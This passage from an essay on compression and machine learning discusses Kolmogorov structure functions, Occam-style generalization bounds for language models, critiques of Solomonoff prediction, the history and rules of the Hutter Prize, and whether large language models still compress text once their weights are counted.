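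The model "all strings of 1,000 digits" has almost no length and leaves 1,000 bits to specify the digits. The model "all strings with exactly 100 ones" takes about 10 bits to state and leaves 464, so those 10 bits shorten the rest by 536. Adding more detail about the digits to the model does not reduce the total. Adding the first half of the digits in compressed form would lengthen the model by about 232 bits and shorten the remainder by the same amount. Putting the whole compressed string in the model would leave no remainder, and the total would still be 474 bits.

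Kolmogorov's rule is to choose the simplest model that gives the shortest total description. Here, that model states only the number of ones. According to the survey *Algorithmic information theory* (2008), it summarises the meaningful information in the string, and the rest of the description is accidental.

But the total length doesn't show whether a model stops at that point. The table above counted 1,000 bits for a list of the digits, but a compressed list would tie with the best model. Two language models could also have the same two-part length while one stores certain passages verbatim in its weights and the other relies on the compressed file to encode them. So a short total shows that the description as a whole exploits some regularity, but not that the weights hold only regularities.

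People who agree on the theory can still disagree about which information in the data is meaningful and which is accidental. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* uses observations governed by gravity as an example and counts the laws of gravity as meaningful and the settings of the particular observation as accidental. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* uses almost the same example but counts the settings as meaningful too, and only the measurement errors as accidental. With enough data and an exact code, Kolmogorov's rule would settle the question, but nobody can compute the structure function, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity.

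Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, apply the structure function to language models. In their theory, models first learn common syntactic patterns and then, as models and data grow, increasingly rare knowledge. A fact that appears in only a few documents is hard to classify as a regularity or an accident. Storing it saves bits whenever it recurs, but storing a fact that occurs only once saves nothing.

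A network can also reduce its loss by using the text it is reading, without storing anything. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, trained networks of 20 million to 750 million weights on 10 billion tokens from long books, varying only the window of preceding text the network could see. Scores on multiple-choice questions answered without reference documents rose until the window reached about 2,000 tokens and then fell. Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that a long window lets a network look up what it would otherwise have to learn.

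### Measuring the regular part

Qiu and colleagues devised a code that leaves out most of the accidental part. It uses two networks, a teacher that trains on real text and a student that trains on text it generates. At each step, the student produces many candidate batches from random numbers that the receiver can reproduce. The encoder picks one so that the chosen text is distributed as if the teacher had written it. The message records only that candidate's number, and the student trains on the chosen batch.

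This takes about as many bits as the divergence between the teacher's and the student's predictions. Where the two agree, the message is almost empty, even if the text is unpredictable. A million coin tosses would therefore take very few bits, because any other million tosses would serve the student just as well. In tests on text and images, the code was ten to a hundred times shorter per token than the prequential code. It is mainly useful for measurement, because the time needed to find the right candidates grows exponentially with the divergence. Qiu and colleagues calculate the length of the message without producing it.

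They then trained networks on 5 billion tokens of each of several kinds of data. Random strings and trivially repetitive ones gave short codes, images gave much longer ones, and text gave the longest, although the images contained more unpredictable detail. This fits the argument from prediction well, because it suggests that text contains a great deal for a network to learn. It doesn't show what kind of structure the network learned, and the code length can overstate how much a trained network retains, because it never decreases when the network forgets something.

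### Short models and new data

A short model can also come with a guarantee about new data. Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth proved an early version of this theorem in 1987, in a paper called "Occam's Razor". In the modern form that Qiu and colleagues state, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + Δ √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

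where L is the model's length in bits, n is the number of independent training examples, and Δ is the largest possible error on one example.

The proof is another counting argument. If someone picks a single model before seeing the data, its training error is unlikely to be much lower than its true error, and the chance of a large gap shrinks exponentially as n grows. Someone who searches through many models is more likely to find one that looks good by luck. But there are at most 2^L models with a code of L bits, so the chance that any of them is misleading is at most 2^L times as large. This is still small if n is large enough compared with L.

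For example, suppose a yes-or-no classifier takes 1,000 bits to describe and has 100,000 training examples. With 99% confidence, its error rate on new examples is at most 5.9 percentage points higher than on the training set. A classifier that stores all 100,000 answers takes 100,000 bits, and its margin is 59 points. That guarantee is useless, because random guessing is wrong only half the time. A classifier with a long description may still do well on new data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

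A good fit by a short model is impressive because there are few short codes. The proof does not require short models to be simple in any ordinary sense. The theorem would still hold if one assigned the short codes to bizarre rules, provided one did so before seeing the data.

For years the theorem was of no use for language models. They have hundreds of times more weights than training documents, according to Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, so a guarantee that treats documents as the examples needs extreme compression. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first guarantees of performance better than guessing, for models with up to about 800 million weights, and presented them as disproof of the claim that larger models are merely better at regurgitating their training data. However,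 the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text, according to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), which treated tokens as the examples instead and obtained guarantees for models with up to 70 billion weights.

Counting tokens weakens the guarantee, because it then covers the expected loss if each next token were redrawn after the same preceding text, not performance on new documents.

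Finzi and colleagues tightened these bounds by accounting for how much the loss varies between tokens. For a typical model with 20 training tokens per weight and 3 bits per weight, they get a gap of about 1.8 nats per token on top of a training loss of around 2. Qiu and colleagues do much better with their teacher-and-student code. They trained character-level models on 2 billion characters of web text, and the guaranteed loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. With training data in proportion to model size, the guaranteed gap at 247 million weights was 0.26 nats. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the features active inside the network, which number in the tens of thousands, instead of the weights.

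| Work | Model | Guaranteed loss in bits | Blind guessing in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finzi and colleagues | Typical model, per token | about 5.5 | 15.6 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 247 million weights, per character | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* | GPT-2 Small, per token | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* | Gemma-2B, per token | 13.6 | 18.0 |

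Per-character and per-token figures aren't comparable with each other, but each row can be compared with guessing. The feature-based guarantee for GPT-2 Small is barely better than guessing, and with 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000 it rises to 20.1 bits, which is worse than guessing. The bound from Qiu and colleagues applies to the student, not to the teacher that trained on real text.

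A small guaranteed gap rules out a model that works mainly by looking up its training text. But the gap is an average over billions of tokens, so the model could still store some passages verbatim. Qiu and colleagues also trained a model on the same 100 million tokens several times. The training loss kept falling, but the code for the model grew even faster, and the guarantee was best after about one pass. As the loss fell further, the model retained more and more of its particular training text.

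### Regularities out of reach

A compressor can find only the regularities that its class of models can express. For example, an ordinary statistical compressor counts how often digits and groups of digits occur, and in pi, groups of the same length all seem to occur about equally often. The compressor therefore needs about 3.32 bits per digit, the same as for random digits, while a program of a few thousand bits can compute as many digits of pi as one likes.

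This example is a problem for anyone who infers from a failure to compress that there is no regularity to find. It doesn't affect Sutskever's argument, which infers regularities from successful compression. There is also a mathematical reply, since *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that universal two-part codes exist. On any data, these codes are at most a constant longer than any other two-part code, and they can in principle express any computable regularity. But a code that can express the formula for pi doesn't supply a method for finding it, and Putnam's argument means that no computable predictor finds every such regularity.

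Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. But a program in one language can start with an interpreter for another, so the lengths of the shortest programs in two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter, whatever the string. If the languages are chosen in advance, this difference becomes negligible per digit as the string grows. Sterkenburg points out that if one picks the string first and then the languages, the difference can be arbitrarily large, since someone could design a language in which a one-bit program prints the complete works of Shakespeare.

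The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. One way to limit this effect is to choose, before seeing the data, a language that people designed for other purposes. Switching between two common languages then changes the length of the shortest description by at most about the length of an interpreter for one written in the other. That might be a few million bits, which is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens in a modern training set. But a particular regularity, such as a rule about how liars talk, might save only a few thousand bits, so whether it shortens the description can still depend on the language.

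### Does the theory justify a preference for simplicity?

Many researchers regard Solomonoff's predictor as a mathematical justification of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simpler explanations. Sterkenburg, a philosopher at LMU Munich, argues that it isn't. The predictor is special because its predictions eventually become right for any source that a computer can simulate. This happens because every such source gets some weight above zero, and the proof doesn't depend on giving shorter programs more weight.

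Swapping the two weights in the example with programs of 20 and 23 bits would make the predictor favour the longer program at first. If the shorter one were right, the predictor would still converge on it and would use at most 3 more bits in total. Sterkenburg adds that one can define the whole family of Solomonoff's predictors without giving short programs any special role.

Defenders can answer that some preference is unavoidable. There are infinitely many programs and the weights can't add up to more than one, so almost all programs must get tiny weights, and any scheme that favours a few is a kind of simplicity ranking. Sterkenburg would agree, but he thinks this makes the word "simplicity" empty. Every predictor corresponds to some measure of length by which the hypotheses it favours are short, so an instruction to prefer short hypotheses rules nothing out until somebody justifies a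 particular measure.

Solomonoff's ideal predictor can't be computed, but in 1997 he suggested that it could be a "gold standard" for real systems to approximate. Sterkenburg objects that any computable method counts as an approximation of it for a suitably chosen universal computer, and that no such approximation is universal or keeps the guarantee that made the ideal attractive. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that different computable approximations don't always converge on the same predictions.

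The more promising defence is based on the behaviour of actual networks. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports, in Sterkenburg's account, that small networks with randomly drawn weights compute simple functions far more often than complicated ones. A function's probability falls roughly as 2 to the minus its complexity, measured with a standard file-compression method. If the real world mostly contains patterns that are simple in the same sense, this would help explain why trained networks do well on new data. However, *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) studies systems less powerful than a universal computer, in which some simple outputs are rare, and concludes that the case for preferring simpler hypotheses is somewhat weaker there but still stands.

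Sterkenburg accepts that the finding about networks is interesting, but he objects to treating it as an approximation of a universal standard of simplicity, because it concerns one kind of network and one kind of compressor. He thinks identifying the bias is only a starting point, and that the useful question is which data the bias suits.

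## What has the prize for compressing Wikipedia shown?

Since 2006, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter has paid people to compress a fixed piece of English Wikipedia into fewer bytes. He counts the program along with the compressed file, for the same reason that the minimum description length principle counts the model. The contest, known as the Hutter Prize, therefore tests in practice the claim that compressing text well requires finding regularities in it. Entrants have found many regularities, but it is much less clear how many of them concern the world that Wikipedia describes.

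### Compression and the Turing test

The reasoning behind the contest comes from the computer scientist Matt Mahoney. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), he argued that optimal text compression is a harder problem than Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, Mahoney imagines a program that can compute the probability P(s) that a person would write any string s, including a whole dialogue. Given a question q, the program could compute the probability of each possible answer a as P(qa)/P(q), where qa is the question followed by the answer, and pick an answer at random according to those probabilities. Its answers would have the same distribution as the person's, so a judge in a Turing test could not tell the two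 apart. An arithmetic coder using the same probabilities would compress human writing as well as any code can. Both tasks require P, and the remaining steps are easy for a computer.

The imitation game is easier than compression because a machine can win it with the wrong probabilities. Suppose a person would call roses red 60% of the time and pink 40%. A machine that always says red gives an ordinary answer in any one conversation, but a compressor that gave "red" a probability of 1 would have no code for "pink".

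Mahoney answers the objection that people converse well but can't compress text. He argues that people do the hard part easily, since anyone can tell that "roses are red" is more likely than "roses are rod". But an arithmetic coder needs exact, repeatable probabilities, which people can't supply because two people wouldn't agree on every number, and one person's numbers would change from day to day.

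The argument concerns a perfect model of human writing, but a contest can only compare imperfect ones, so the argument doesn't establish that each byte saved brings a program closer to conversation. Mahoney looked for evidence of this in 1999. He swapped pairs of letters within words, pairs of words, or pairs of phrases in Thomas Hardy's novel *Far from the Madding Crowd*. The swaps are reversible, so they preserve the text's information, but they damage its spelling, grammar or sense. The better a compressor did on the original novel, the more its output grew after the swaps. Better compressors were therefore making more use of grammar and, if the order of phrases is a fair stand-in for it, of meaning. The best of the seven programs still needed 1.94 bits per character.

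### The rules and their reasons

Hutter gives his motive on the Hutter Prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*: "While intelligence is a slippery concept, file sizes are hard numbers." According to Mahoney's summary, Hutter proved in 2000 that an agent seeking rewards in an unknown world does best by assuming that the shortest program consistent with its observations runs that world. Jim Bowery, a contributor to an online compression forum, suggested Wikipedia as the text, and Hutter put up the money. In 2006 the fund was €50,000 for a 100 MB file. In 2020 Hutter raised the fund to €500,000 and enlarged the file to 1 GB, the first billion bytes of a Wikipedia dump from March 2006. An entry must beat the record by at least 1% to win, and each percent of improvement earns 1% of the fund.

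An entry must restore the file exactly. Hutter explains in the Hutter Prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, that a lossy compression contest would need a fair way to separate errors from information, and the distinction isn't obvious. For example, typos that swap y and z depend on a country's keyboard layout, so they probably correlate with the article's subject, and a compressor that found the correlation would save bits.

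An entry's score is the size of its compressor plus the size of the self-extracting archive it produces. The archive includes the decompressor, because an uncounted decompressor could contain the whole file. Hutter also counts the compressor, because otherwise an entrant could make the archive in advance by any means, including weeks of handwork, and submit a "compressor" that just prints it.

Under the Hutter Prize rules, programs may not read any other file, dictionary or network. An entrant who wants to use outside knowledge has to put it inside the program, where it adds to the size being scored.

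Each program has about 50 hours on an ordinary processor, with 10 GB of memory and no graphics chips (GPUs), which companies use to train language models. Hutter limits computing because he wants to reward ideas rather than spending. One of the most successful early contestants wrote to him that the nearest computer with even 512 MB of memory was a 20-minute bicycle ride from home. With unlimited computing, an entrant could also approach the shortest description by trying every program. Hutter excludes GPUs mainly because they favour algorithms that do the same operation on many numbers at once, which he thinks discourages other ideas.

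### Eighteen years of records

| Date | Author | File | Total bytes | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | Matt Mahoney (baseline) | 100 MB | 18,324,887 | 1.466 |
| September 2006 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 100 MB | 17,073,018 | 1.366 |
| May 2007 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 100 MB | 16,481,655 | 1.319 |
| May 2009 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 100 MB | 15,949,688 | 1.276 |
| November 2017 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 100 MB | 15,284,944 | 1.223 |
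| July 2019 | Alexander Rhatushnyak (baseline) | 1 GB | 116,673,681 | 0.933 |
| May 2021 | Artemiy Margaritov | 1 GB | 115,352,938 | 0.923 |
| July 2023 | Saurabh Kumar | 1 GB | 114,156,155 | 0.913 |
| February 2024 | Kaido Orav | 1 GB | 112,578,322 | 0.901 |
| September 2024 | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | 1 GB | 110,793,128 | 0.886 |

The total for the small file fell by 17% in eleven years, and the total for the large one fell by 5% in five years. The drop between 2017 and 2019 comes almost entirely from the change of file. A version of Rhatushnyak's program needed 1.20 bits per byte on the first 100 MB and 0.93 on the whole gigabyte, because a longer file gives a program more to learn from. The larger file also has a stretch in the middle that is unusually easy to compress. *About the Test Data* (Mahoney, 2006) describes many articles there on American towns, all in one style and apparently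 generated from a table of census data.

As of late June 2026, the Hutter Prize page listed no award after 2024, and the eight awards listed total less than €40,000. New entries are still coming. *cmix-obias*, published in August 2026, builds on a program by Ibrahim Marcouch that itself builds on the 2024 winner. It adds, among other things, a small pre-trained network whose weights take 23,002 bytes. If the compressor and the archive each need a copy, those weights must shorten the compressed text by about 46,000 bytes to be worth including. That is 0.04% of the record size, so even in this contest a small amount of stored learning can save more bytes than it adds.

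At 0.6 bits per letter, Shannon's lower estimate for English, the file would compress to 75 MB, which Hutter treats as a rough figure for human ability. The present record lies within Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter. Mahoney believes that a program that compresses this file as well as people can predict it will have solved the problem of modelling language. Nobody has measured how well people predict this file, with its tables and markup, so by that standard the contest could be nearly over or barely half done.

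### Programs that break the limits

Mahoney ranks compressors on the same gigabyte without the prize's limits on time, memory and hardware. In March 2026 two programs stood ahead of the prize winner in Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*:

| Program | Total bytes | Time to compress | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| nncp | 107,261,318 | 2.8 days | 7.6 GB |
| cmix | 108,244,767 | 7.2 days | 31 GB |
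| fx2-cmix (the 2024 prize winner) | 110,351,665 | 3.1 days | 8.8 GB |
| gzip | 322,630,796 | under 2 minutes | 1.6 MB |

The figure for fx2-cmix is lower than its prize score because this ranking doesn't count the compressor's size. The times come from different machines, so they are only roughly comparable.

Fabrice Bellard's nncp, the first-placed program, uses a transformer, the type of neural network in today's language models. An earlier version had 56 million weights, which at one byte each would take up half of the archive. The archive holds none of them, because nncp writes a prequential code and the decompressor trains its own copy of the network. The zipped decompressor is only 629 kilobytes.

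This arrangement addresses the complaint that counting the program rules out neural networks. But on a gigabyte of text, the transformer, which is the design behind modern language models, beats the 2024 prize winner's assembly of hand-built parts by only 2.8%. This suggests that much of the difference between nncp and a commercial language model comes from the size of the model and the amount of text it was trained on.

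### How the 2024 winner works

*fx2-cmix* (Orav and Knoll, 2024) describes a program with 461 small models. Programs in this family predict a file one bit at a time, and all the models predict the same bit. One model might use what followed earlier occurrences of the last few characters, another the previous words, and another the same column in the row above. A separate mixer combines their predictions into one probability.

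The mixer combines the models' predictions by raising each model's odds to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. If one model gives odds of 9 to 1 that the next bit is a 1, another gives 3 to 1, and each has a weight of one half, the combined odds are √9 × √3, or about 5.2 to 1, a probability of 0.84. After each bit, the mixer shifts weight towards the models that predicted it better. Different models therefore have the most weight in different places, such as inside a table or in the middle of a sentence.

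Several parts of the program rely on grammar. It has a dictionary of 44,515 words, and it strips endings from words so that related forms count together. It also sorts some words into classes such as articles and conjunctions, and keeps several lists of recent words, some of which leave out words in those classes. For the phrase "the president of the republic", one list would hold only "president" and "republic", so the program can learn that the second often follows the first regardless of the small words between them. Orav and Knoll credit the new word classes with large reductions in compressed size.

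Other parts concern format. The program recognises lists, tables, links, templates and mathematical notation, and leaves some of the words inside them out of its own lists.

Before compression, the compressor reorders the articles so that similar ones are close together and the models can use what they have just learned from one article to predict the next. To choose the order, Orav and Knoll used voyage-large-2-instruct, an outside neural network that turns each article into a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar lists for articles on similar subjects. They reduced each list to a single number, sorted the articles by it, grouped them into clusters, and moved some types of page to the end by hand.

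The entry includes the resulting order but no part of that outside network. The number of bytes the order adds can be calculated from the published sizes. The compressor is 441,463 bytes long, and the archive consists of 110,111,245 bytes of compressed text and 240,420 bytes for the decompressor and its dictionary. The compressor is therefore 201,043 bytes larger than the decompressor, which is exactly the size of a file that only the compressor unpacks, almost certainly the list of articles. So a network with a wide knowledge of subjects contributed to the record, and its contribution is fully counted in the entry's size, at about 0.2% of the total.

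Orav and Knoll's machine processed about 4,000 bytes a second, whether compressing or decompressing, and needed up to 65 of the 68 hours that the rules allow for a processor of its speed. They had removed 13 predictors and three mixers from the previous winning program to free up time for more elaborate ones elsewhere.

### Knowledge, grammar or formatting?

Hutter illustrates the need for understanding with a passage about HTML from which he has deleted twelve words. Simple string matching recovers a few of them, because "HTML and XML" appears earlier in the passage. A reader of English can restore "two" before "types". Only somebody who knows markup languages is likely to think of "SGML". Hutter concludes that the more one understands, the more one can delete from a text without loss.

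That seems right, but the file size adds all these savings together, so a byte saved on a closing bracket counts as much as one saved on SGML. This is the main doubt about the contest in *The Hutter Prize*, a 2026 lecture by Alex Fraser of the Technical University of Munich: nobody knows whether the winning programs are learning syntax, semantics or just formatting. Fraser notes that they often exploit the file's markup and Wikipedia's conventions.

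Compressors have plenty of formatting to exploit, since about a quarter of the file consists of tables, links, tags and other markup, and 85,560 of its 243,426 article titles only redirect to other titles. But a 2006 experiment by Mahoney suggests that formatting isn't the whole explanation. He removed the markup, tables and citations, put everything in lower case and spelled out the digits, which left 713 MB of letters and spaces. Most of the best compressors did about as well on this clean text as on the original, usually within 3%. If their results had depended on easy markup rather than on modelling English well, they should have done clearly worse on the clean text. The test isn't perfect, because removing capitals and punctuation also makes text easier to predict, and the programs of 2006 had much less machinery for Wikipedia's format than recent winners have.

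Fraser also thinks that deep semantic understanding adds more to the size of the model than it saves in bits. Given the figures above, I doubt that size is the obstacle, at least for hand-written code. Shortening the compressed text by 0.2% would make up for an extra 100 kilobytes in both the compressor and the archive. The time limit and the supply of text look like tighter constraints. With no outside data and a program of a few hundred kilobytes, an entry that reaches an article on Lisbon has to get almost all its information about Portugal from earlier in the same file.

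Reordering the articles is the strongest sign that subject matter counts, since entrants' compressed files end up smaller even with the new order stored. It shows that knowing what an article is about helps predict its words. However, that knowledge came from a network trained elsewhere, and the 461 models may benefit simply because the same names and phrases recur sooner. The published descriptions suggest that the savings come from both grammar and formatting, but Orav and Knoll don't break them down.

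### Tuning, scale and noise

Entrants know the file in advance, and the rules allow a program to fail on any other input. Fraser suspects that recent winning programs fit this one file too closely, though he exempts PAQ8, the older family they descend from. The article order is a clear example of this close fit, since it is useless for any other text.

Hutter has two answers. First, hand-made tables add to the size of both the compressor and the archive, so a short program that learns the same regularities from the text should give a smaller total, and it would work on other text too. Second, he thinks that tuning a program to a broad sample of human knowledge tunes it to do what people do. The first answer is good against storing content, since all of fx2-cmix apart from the compressed text is about 0.7 MB, while the record has fallen by 5.9 MB since 2019. It is weaker against fine adjustment,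 because a setting chosen from a thousand alternatives takes only about ten bits to write down and may help only on this file.

In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, the essayist Gwern Branwen admires the size rule but thinks it has made the contest irrelevant. Modern systems improve by growing, and a contest with one gigabyte of text can't reward that. A model that is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text needs 800 terabytes of text to make up for its size. Branwen says the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in twenty years, apart from supplying researchers with two useful test files.

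Mahoney chose a small file partly on purpose. He estimated that a person takes in about a gigabyte of language over a lifetime, and people can judge sentences they have never seen by applying rules. With a much larger collection, he argued, a program could count how often each phrase occurs instead of learning the rules. The small file is therefore a real advantage for testing whether compression forces a program to find regularities. Hutter adds that a large network can take part if it learns while compressing, as nncp does, though he concedes that such networks are too slow for his limits. Neither reply answers Branwen's main point, that abilities appearing only after a model has read trillions of words can't appear in this contest.

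One complaint is that programs must restore the text exactly, so they use bits on user names, timestamps and typos that no amount of understanding would predict. Hutter answers that this noise takes about the same number of bits for every entrant, so it doesn't affect who wins. It does make the percentage improvements smaller, because the same saving is a smaller part of a larger total.

Mahoney similarly defends ignoring differences of wording. He argues that if there are 1,000 ways to write a sentence with the same meaning, choosing among them takes only about 10 bits. But a sentence of 100 characters takes about 90 bits at the present record, so by his figure the choice of words would make up a ninth of the file, more than twice the improvement since 2019. A program could make real progress in capturing what sentences mean and still shrink the file only a little if its guesses at the phrasing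 stayed the same.

### Other ways to stop a program from storing the answers

According to its *Rules and Conditions*, the Global Data Compression Competition also compresses the decompressor with a standard tool and adds the resulting size to the score. Entrants cannot see part of the test data, which makes tuning harder.

*The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest at the University of Aveiro in Portugal that capped the decompressor at 1 MB, instead of counting its size, and allowed 8 GB of memory. Entrants practised on eight public files, and the organisers tested the 117 valid compressors on eight hidden files of related kinds, including Wikipedia text, protein sequences, program code, raw astronomical images and pseudorandom data. The programs with the most elaborate models produced the smallest files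 but were slow. Several of a selected group also matched or beat established compressors on four large outside collections. So hidden tests are workable, and careful modelling can carry over to new files. But text was only one of many types of data, so the results bear less on language than those of the Hutter Prize.

Branwen would drop the size rule and score programs on text that hasn't been written yet. Entrants would train on a public copy of Wikipedia, submit their systems, and earn points for predicting the edits of the following month or year. Each would receive the reigning champion's predictions, so that only improvements on them would count. Unlike a contest to compress a frozen file, this one would test whether a model can anticipate which facts will go out of date. But a model could then be any size that fit within the computing budget, so a good score would show that it predicts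 well, but no longer that it does so with a short description.

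## Do large language models still compress once the model itself is counted?

Large language models compress English text further than any hand-built compressor when the weights aren't counted. Under the Hutter Prize's rule, which adds the size of the decompressor to that of the compressed file, a large model would do badly on any file of ordinary size. But the weights would add very little to the total if the text being compressed were the trillions of tokens the model trained on.

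### A gigabyte of text, pictures and speech

In 2023 Delétang and colleagues used pretrained language models with arithmetic coding to compress three one-gigabyte files: Wikipedia text from the Hutter Prize, greyscale patches of ImageNet photographs, and LibriSpeech recordings of people reading books aloud. They cut each file into 2,048-byte pieces, which the language models compressed independently. For ordinary compression programs, the table gives the better result from compressing the file whole or in separate pieces. All sizes are percentages of the original.

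| Compressor | Text | Pictures | Speech | Text, with weights counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 68.6 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (used by 7-Zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG (image format) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (audio format) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 | 88.9 |
| Small network, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
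| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Although Chinchilla was trained on text, it compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. The paper's abstract reports compression rates of 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, which are better than those in its results table, but Chinchilla beats PNG and FLAC on either set of figures.

Delétang and colleagues attribute Chinchilla's success with pictures to learning within each piece of data, since the compression rate improves as the model reads further into it. The small network, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the pictures. Chinchilla's success is weak evidence of any knowledge about pictures. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, and a predictor that learns this from a few hundred numbers can save bits without any information about what the photograph shows.

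The last column adds the weights at 2 bytes each. Chinchilla's weights take 140 GB, so the compressed gigabyte and the model together are 140 times the size of the original. Compressing the weights saves little space. When Delétang and colleagues tried it on a network of 38 million weights, gzip shrank them by 8% and LZMA2 by 11%.

The small network compressed better than LZMA2 even with its weights counted, though not nearly as well as the prize record of about 11%. Each file has a best model size, beyond which extra weights add more bytes than they save, and this size grows with the file. Chinchilla saves about 147 MB more per gigabyte of text than LZMA2, so it would have to compress about 950 GB of similar text before the savings offset the size of its weights.

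### A much smaller model

*Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) describes a compressor built around SmolLM2, a language model with only 135 million weights that runs on a cheap graphics card. The compressor shrinks the first 100 MB of the Wikipedia file to 11.74 MB. But the model's weights take up about 500 MB, so the weights and the compressed file together are about five times the size of the original. The table compares Nacrith with other programs on the same 100 MB, using figures that Tacconelli measured or collected.

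| Program | Compressed file | Trained weights needed | Total, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| xz | 24.9 MB | none | 25% |
| nncp | 14.9 MB | none | 15% |
| ts_zip | 13.9 MB | 169 MB | 183% |
| FineZip with Llama 3 8B | 12.8 MB | 16 GB | about 16,000% |
| Nacrith | 11.7 MB | about 500 MB | about 510% |

Tacconelli answers that users can spread the size of the weights over many files, and the same assumption underlies other compressors based on language models. Nacrith saves about 0.25 bits per byte over nncp, so it would have to compress roughly 16 GB of similar text before the savings equaled the size of its weights. The true figure may be higher, because nncp keeps learning as it reads. On the full gigabyte, nncp needed only 0.86 bits per byte, less than the 0.94 that Nacrith needs on the first 100 MB, although the rest of that file is easier to compress.

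Tacconelli acknowledges that SmolLM2 had almost certainly trained on Wikipedia, so some of Nacrith's success may come from memorisation. He therefore tested it on a British government report on deprivation that came out a year after the model. Nacrith needed 0.72 bits per byte for the report, compared with 0.92 for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which SmolLM2 had probably seen. He concludes that memorisation isn't the main explanation.

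Every compressor does better on the government report than on *Alice*, so comparing Nacrith's results on the two texts is misleading by itself. gzip, for example, needs 2.19 bits per byte for the report and 2.85 for *Alice*. Nacrith's lead over another program is a fairer measure. Its output was 44% smaller than cmix's on *Alice* and 37% smaller on the report, so it kept most of its advantage on unseen text. The report is only one document, though, and earlier editions in its series may have been in the training data.

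Much of Nacrith's performance also comes from parts other than the language model. An arithmetic coder must reserve at least one slot for every token, so in a coder with 65,536 slots, SmolLM2's 49,152 tokens leave only a quarter of the slots to represent the model's predictions. On the first megabyte of the Wikipedia file, a coder with more slots cut the output from 1.82 to 1.30 bits per byte. Tacconelli later added a table of word sequences that had already occurred in the file, and used its high-confidence predictions in place of the language model's. That saved another 0.39 bits per byte. The compressed size reflects the whole program, and simple counting of repeated phrases contributed a large part of the result here.

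### Charging the weights to the training text

The minimum description length principle adds the size of a model to the size of the data compressed with it. For a language model, the natural data to count is its training text rather than a single file, because the weights were learned from that text. Delétang and colleagues point out that a large model needs terabytes of data before its weights stop dominating the total, and the training sets of current models are that large.

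The calculation requires a model with published training details. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives these for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 family of open models. The larger version has 32 billion weights and was pre-trained on 5.5 trillion tokens. Two of the numbers below are assumptions.

| Item | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 32 billion × 16 bits = 64 GB | published |
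| Training tokens | 5.5 trillion | published |
| Bytes of text per token | 4 | assumed |
| Original text | 22 TB | follows |
| Loss | 2 nats, or 2.89 bits, per token | assumed |
| Encoded text | 1.98 TB | follows |
| Weights plus encoded text | 2.05 TB, or 9.3% of the original | follows |

English web text typically has four bytes per token, though tokens in code and mathematics are usually shorter. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) also multiplies the token count by four to get 23.7 TB for the smaller OLMo 3 model, but it uses four bytes as the space needed to store each token's number in the vocabulary, so its figure doesn't confirm the length of the text.

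The loss is the less certain assumption, because Ettinger and colleagues show it as a curve. The total would be 7% of the original size at a loss of 1.5 nats and 12% at 2.5 nats. The 200 billion tokens of two later training stages would hardly change the result. Repeated documents would matter more, since the developers deliberately included some text more than once and any compressor can store a repeat in little space. Measuring against the original size therefore somewhat overstates how well the model compresses.

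The weights add only 0.3% of the original size, or 0.023 bits per byte (0.09 bits per token), whatever the loss. OLMo 3 therefore gives a shorter total description than any rival program that needs at least 0.023 bits per byte more to encode the same text. Nacrith's tiny model beat cmix by about 0.4 bits per byte on the government report. Programs like cmix would improve with more text to learn from, but nobody has run one on 22 TB. That would take over 170 years at the 2024 Hutter Prize winner's speed of 4,000 bytes a second.

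By this measure, large models compress their training text even when their weights are counted. The weights must therefore capture regularities that recur across the text, though they may also store some passages word for word.

A receiver still needs the weights to decode a new file, even if their size has already been counted toward the training text. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) points out that a code length depends on what the decoder already has. A message can be short because most of the information is in the decoder, not because the text contains little of it. Someone who already has OLMo 3 can receive a book in very few bits, but someone without it would first need 64 GB.

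### Counting the cost of learning

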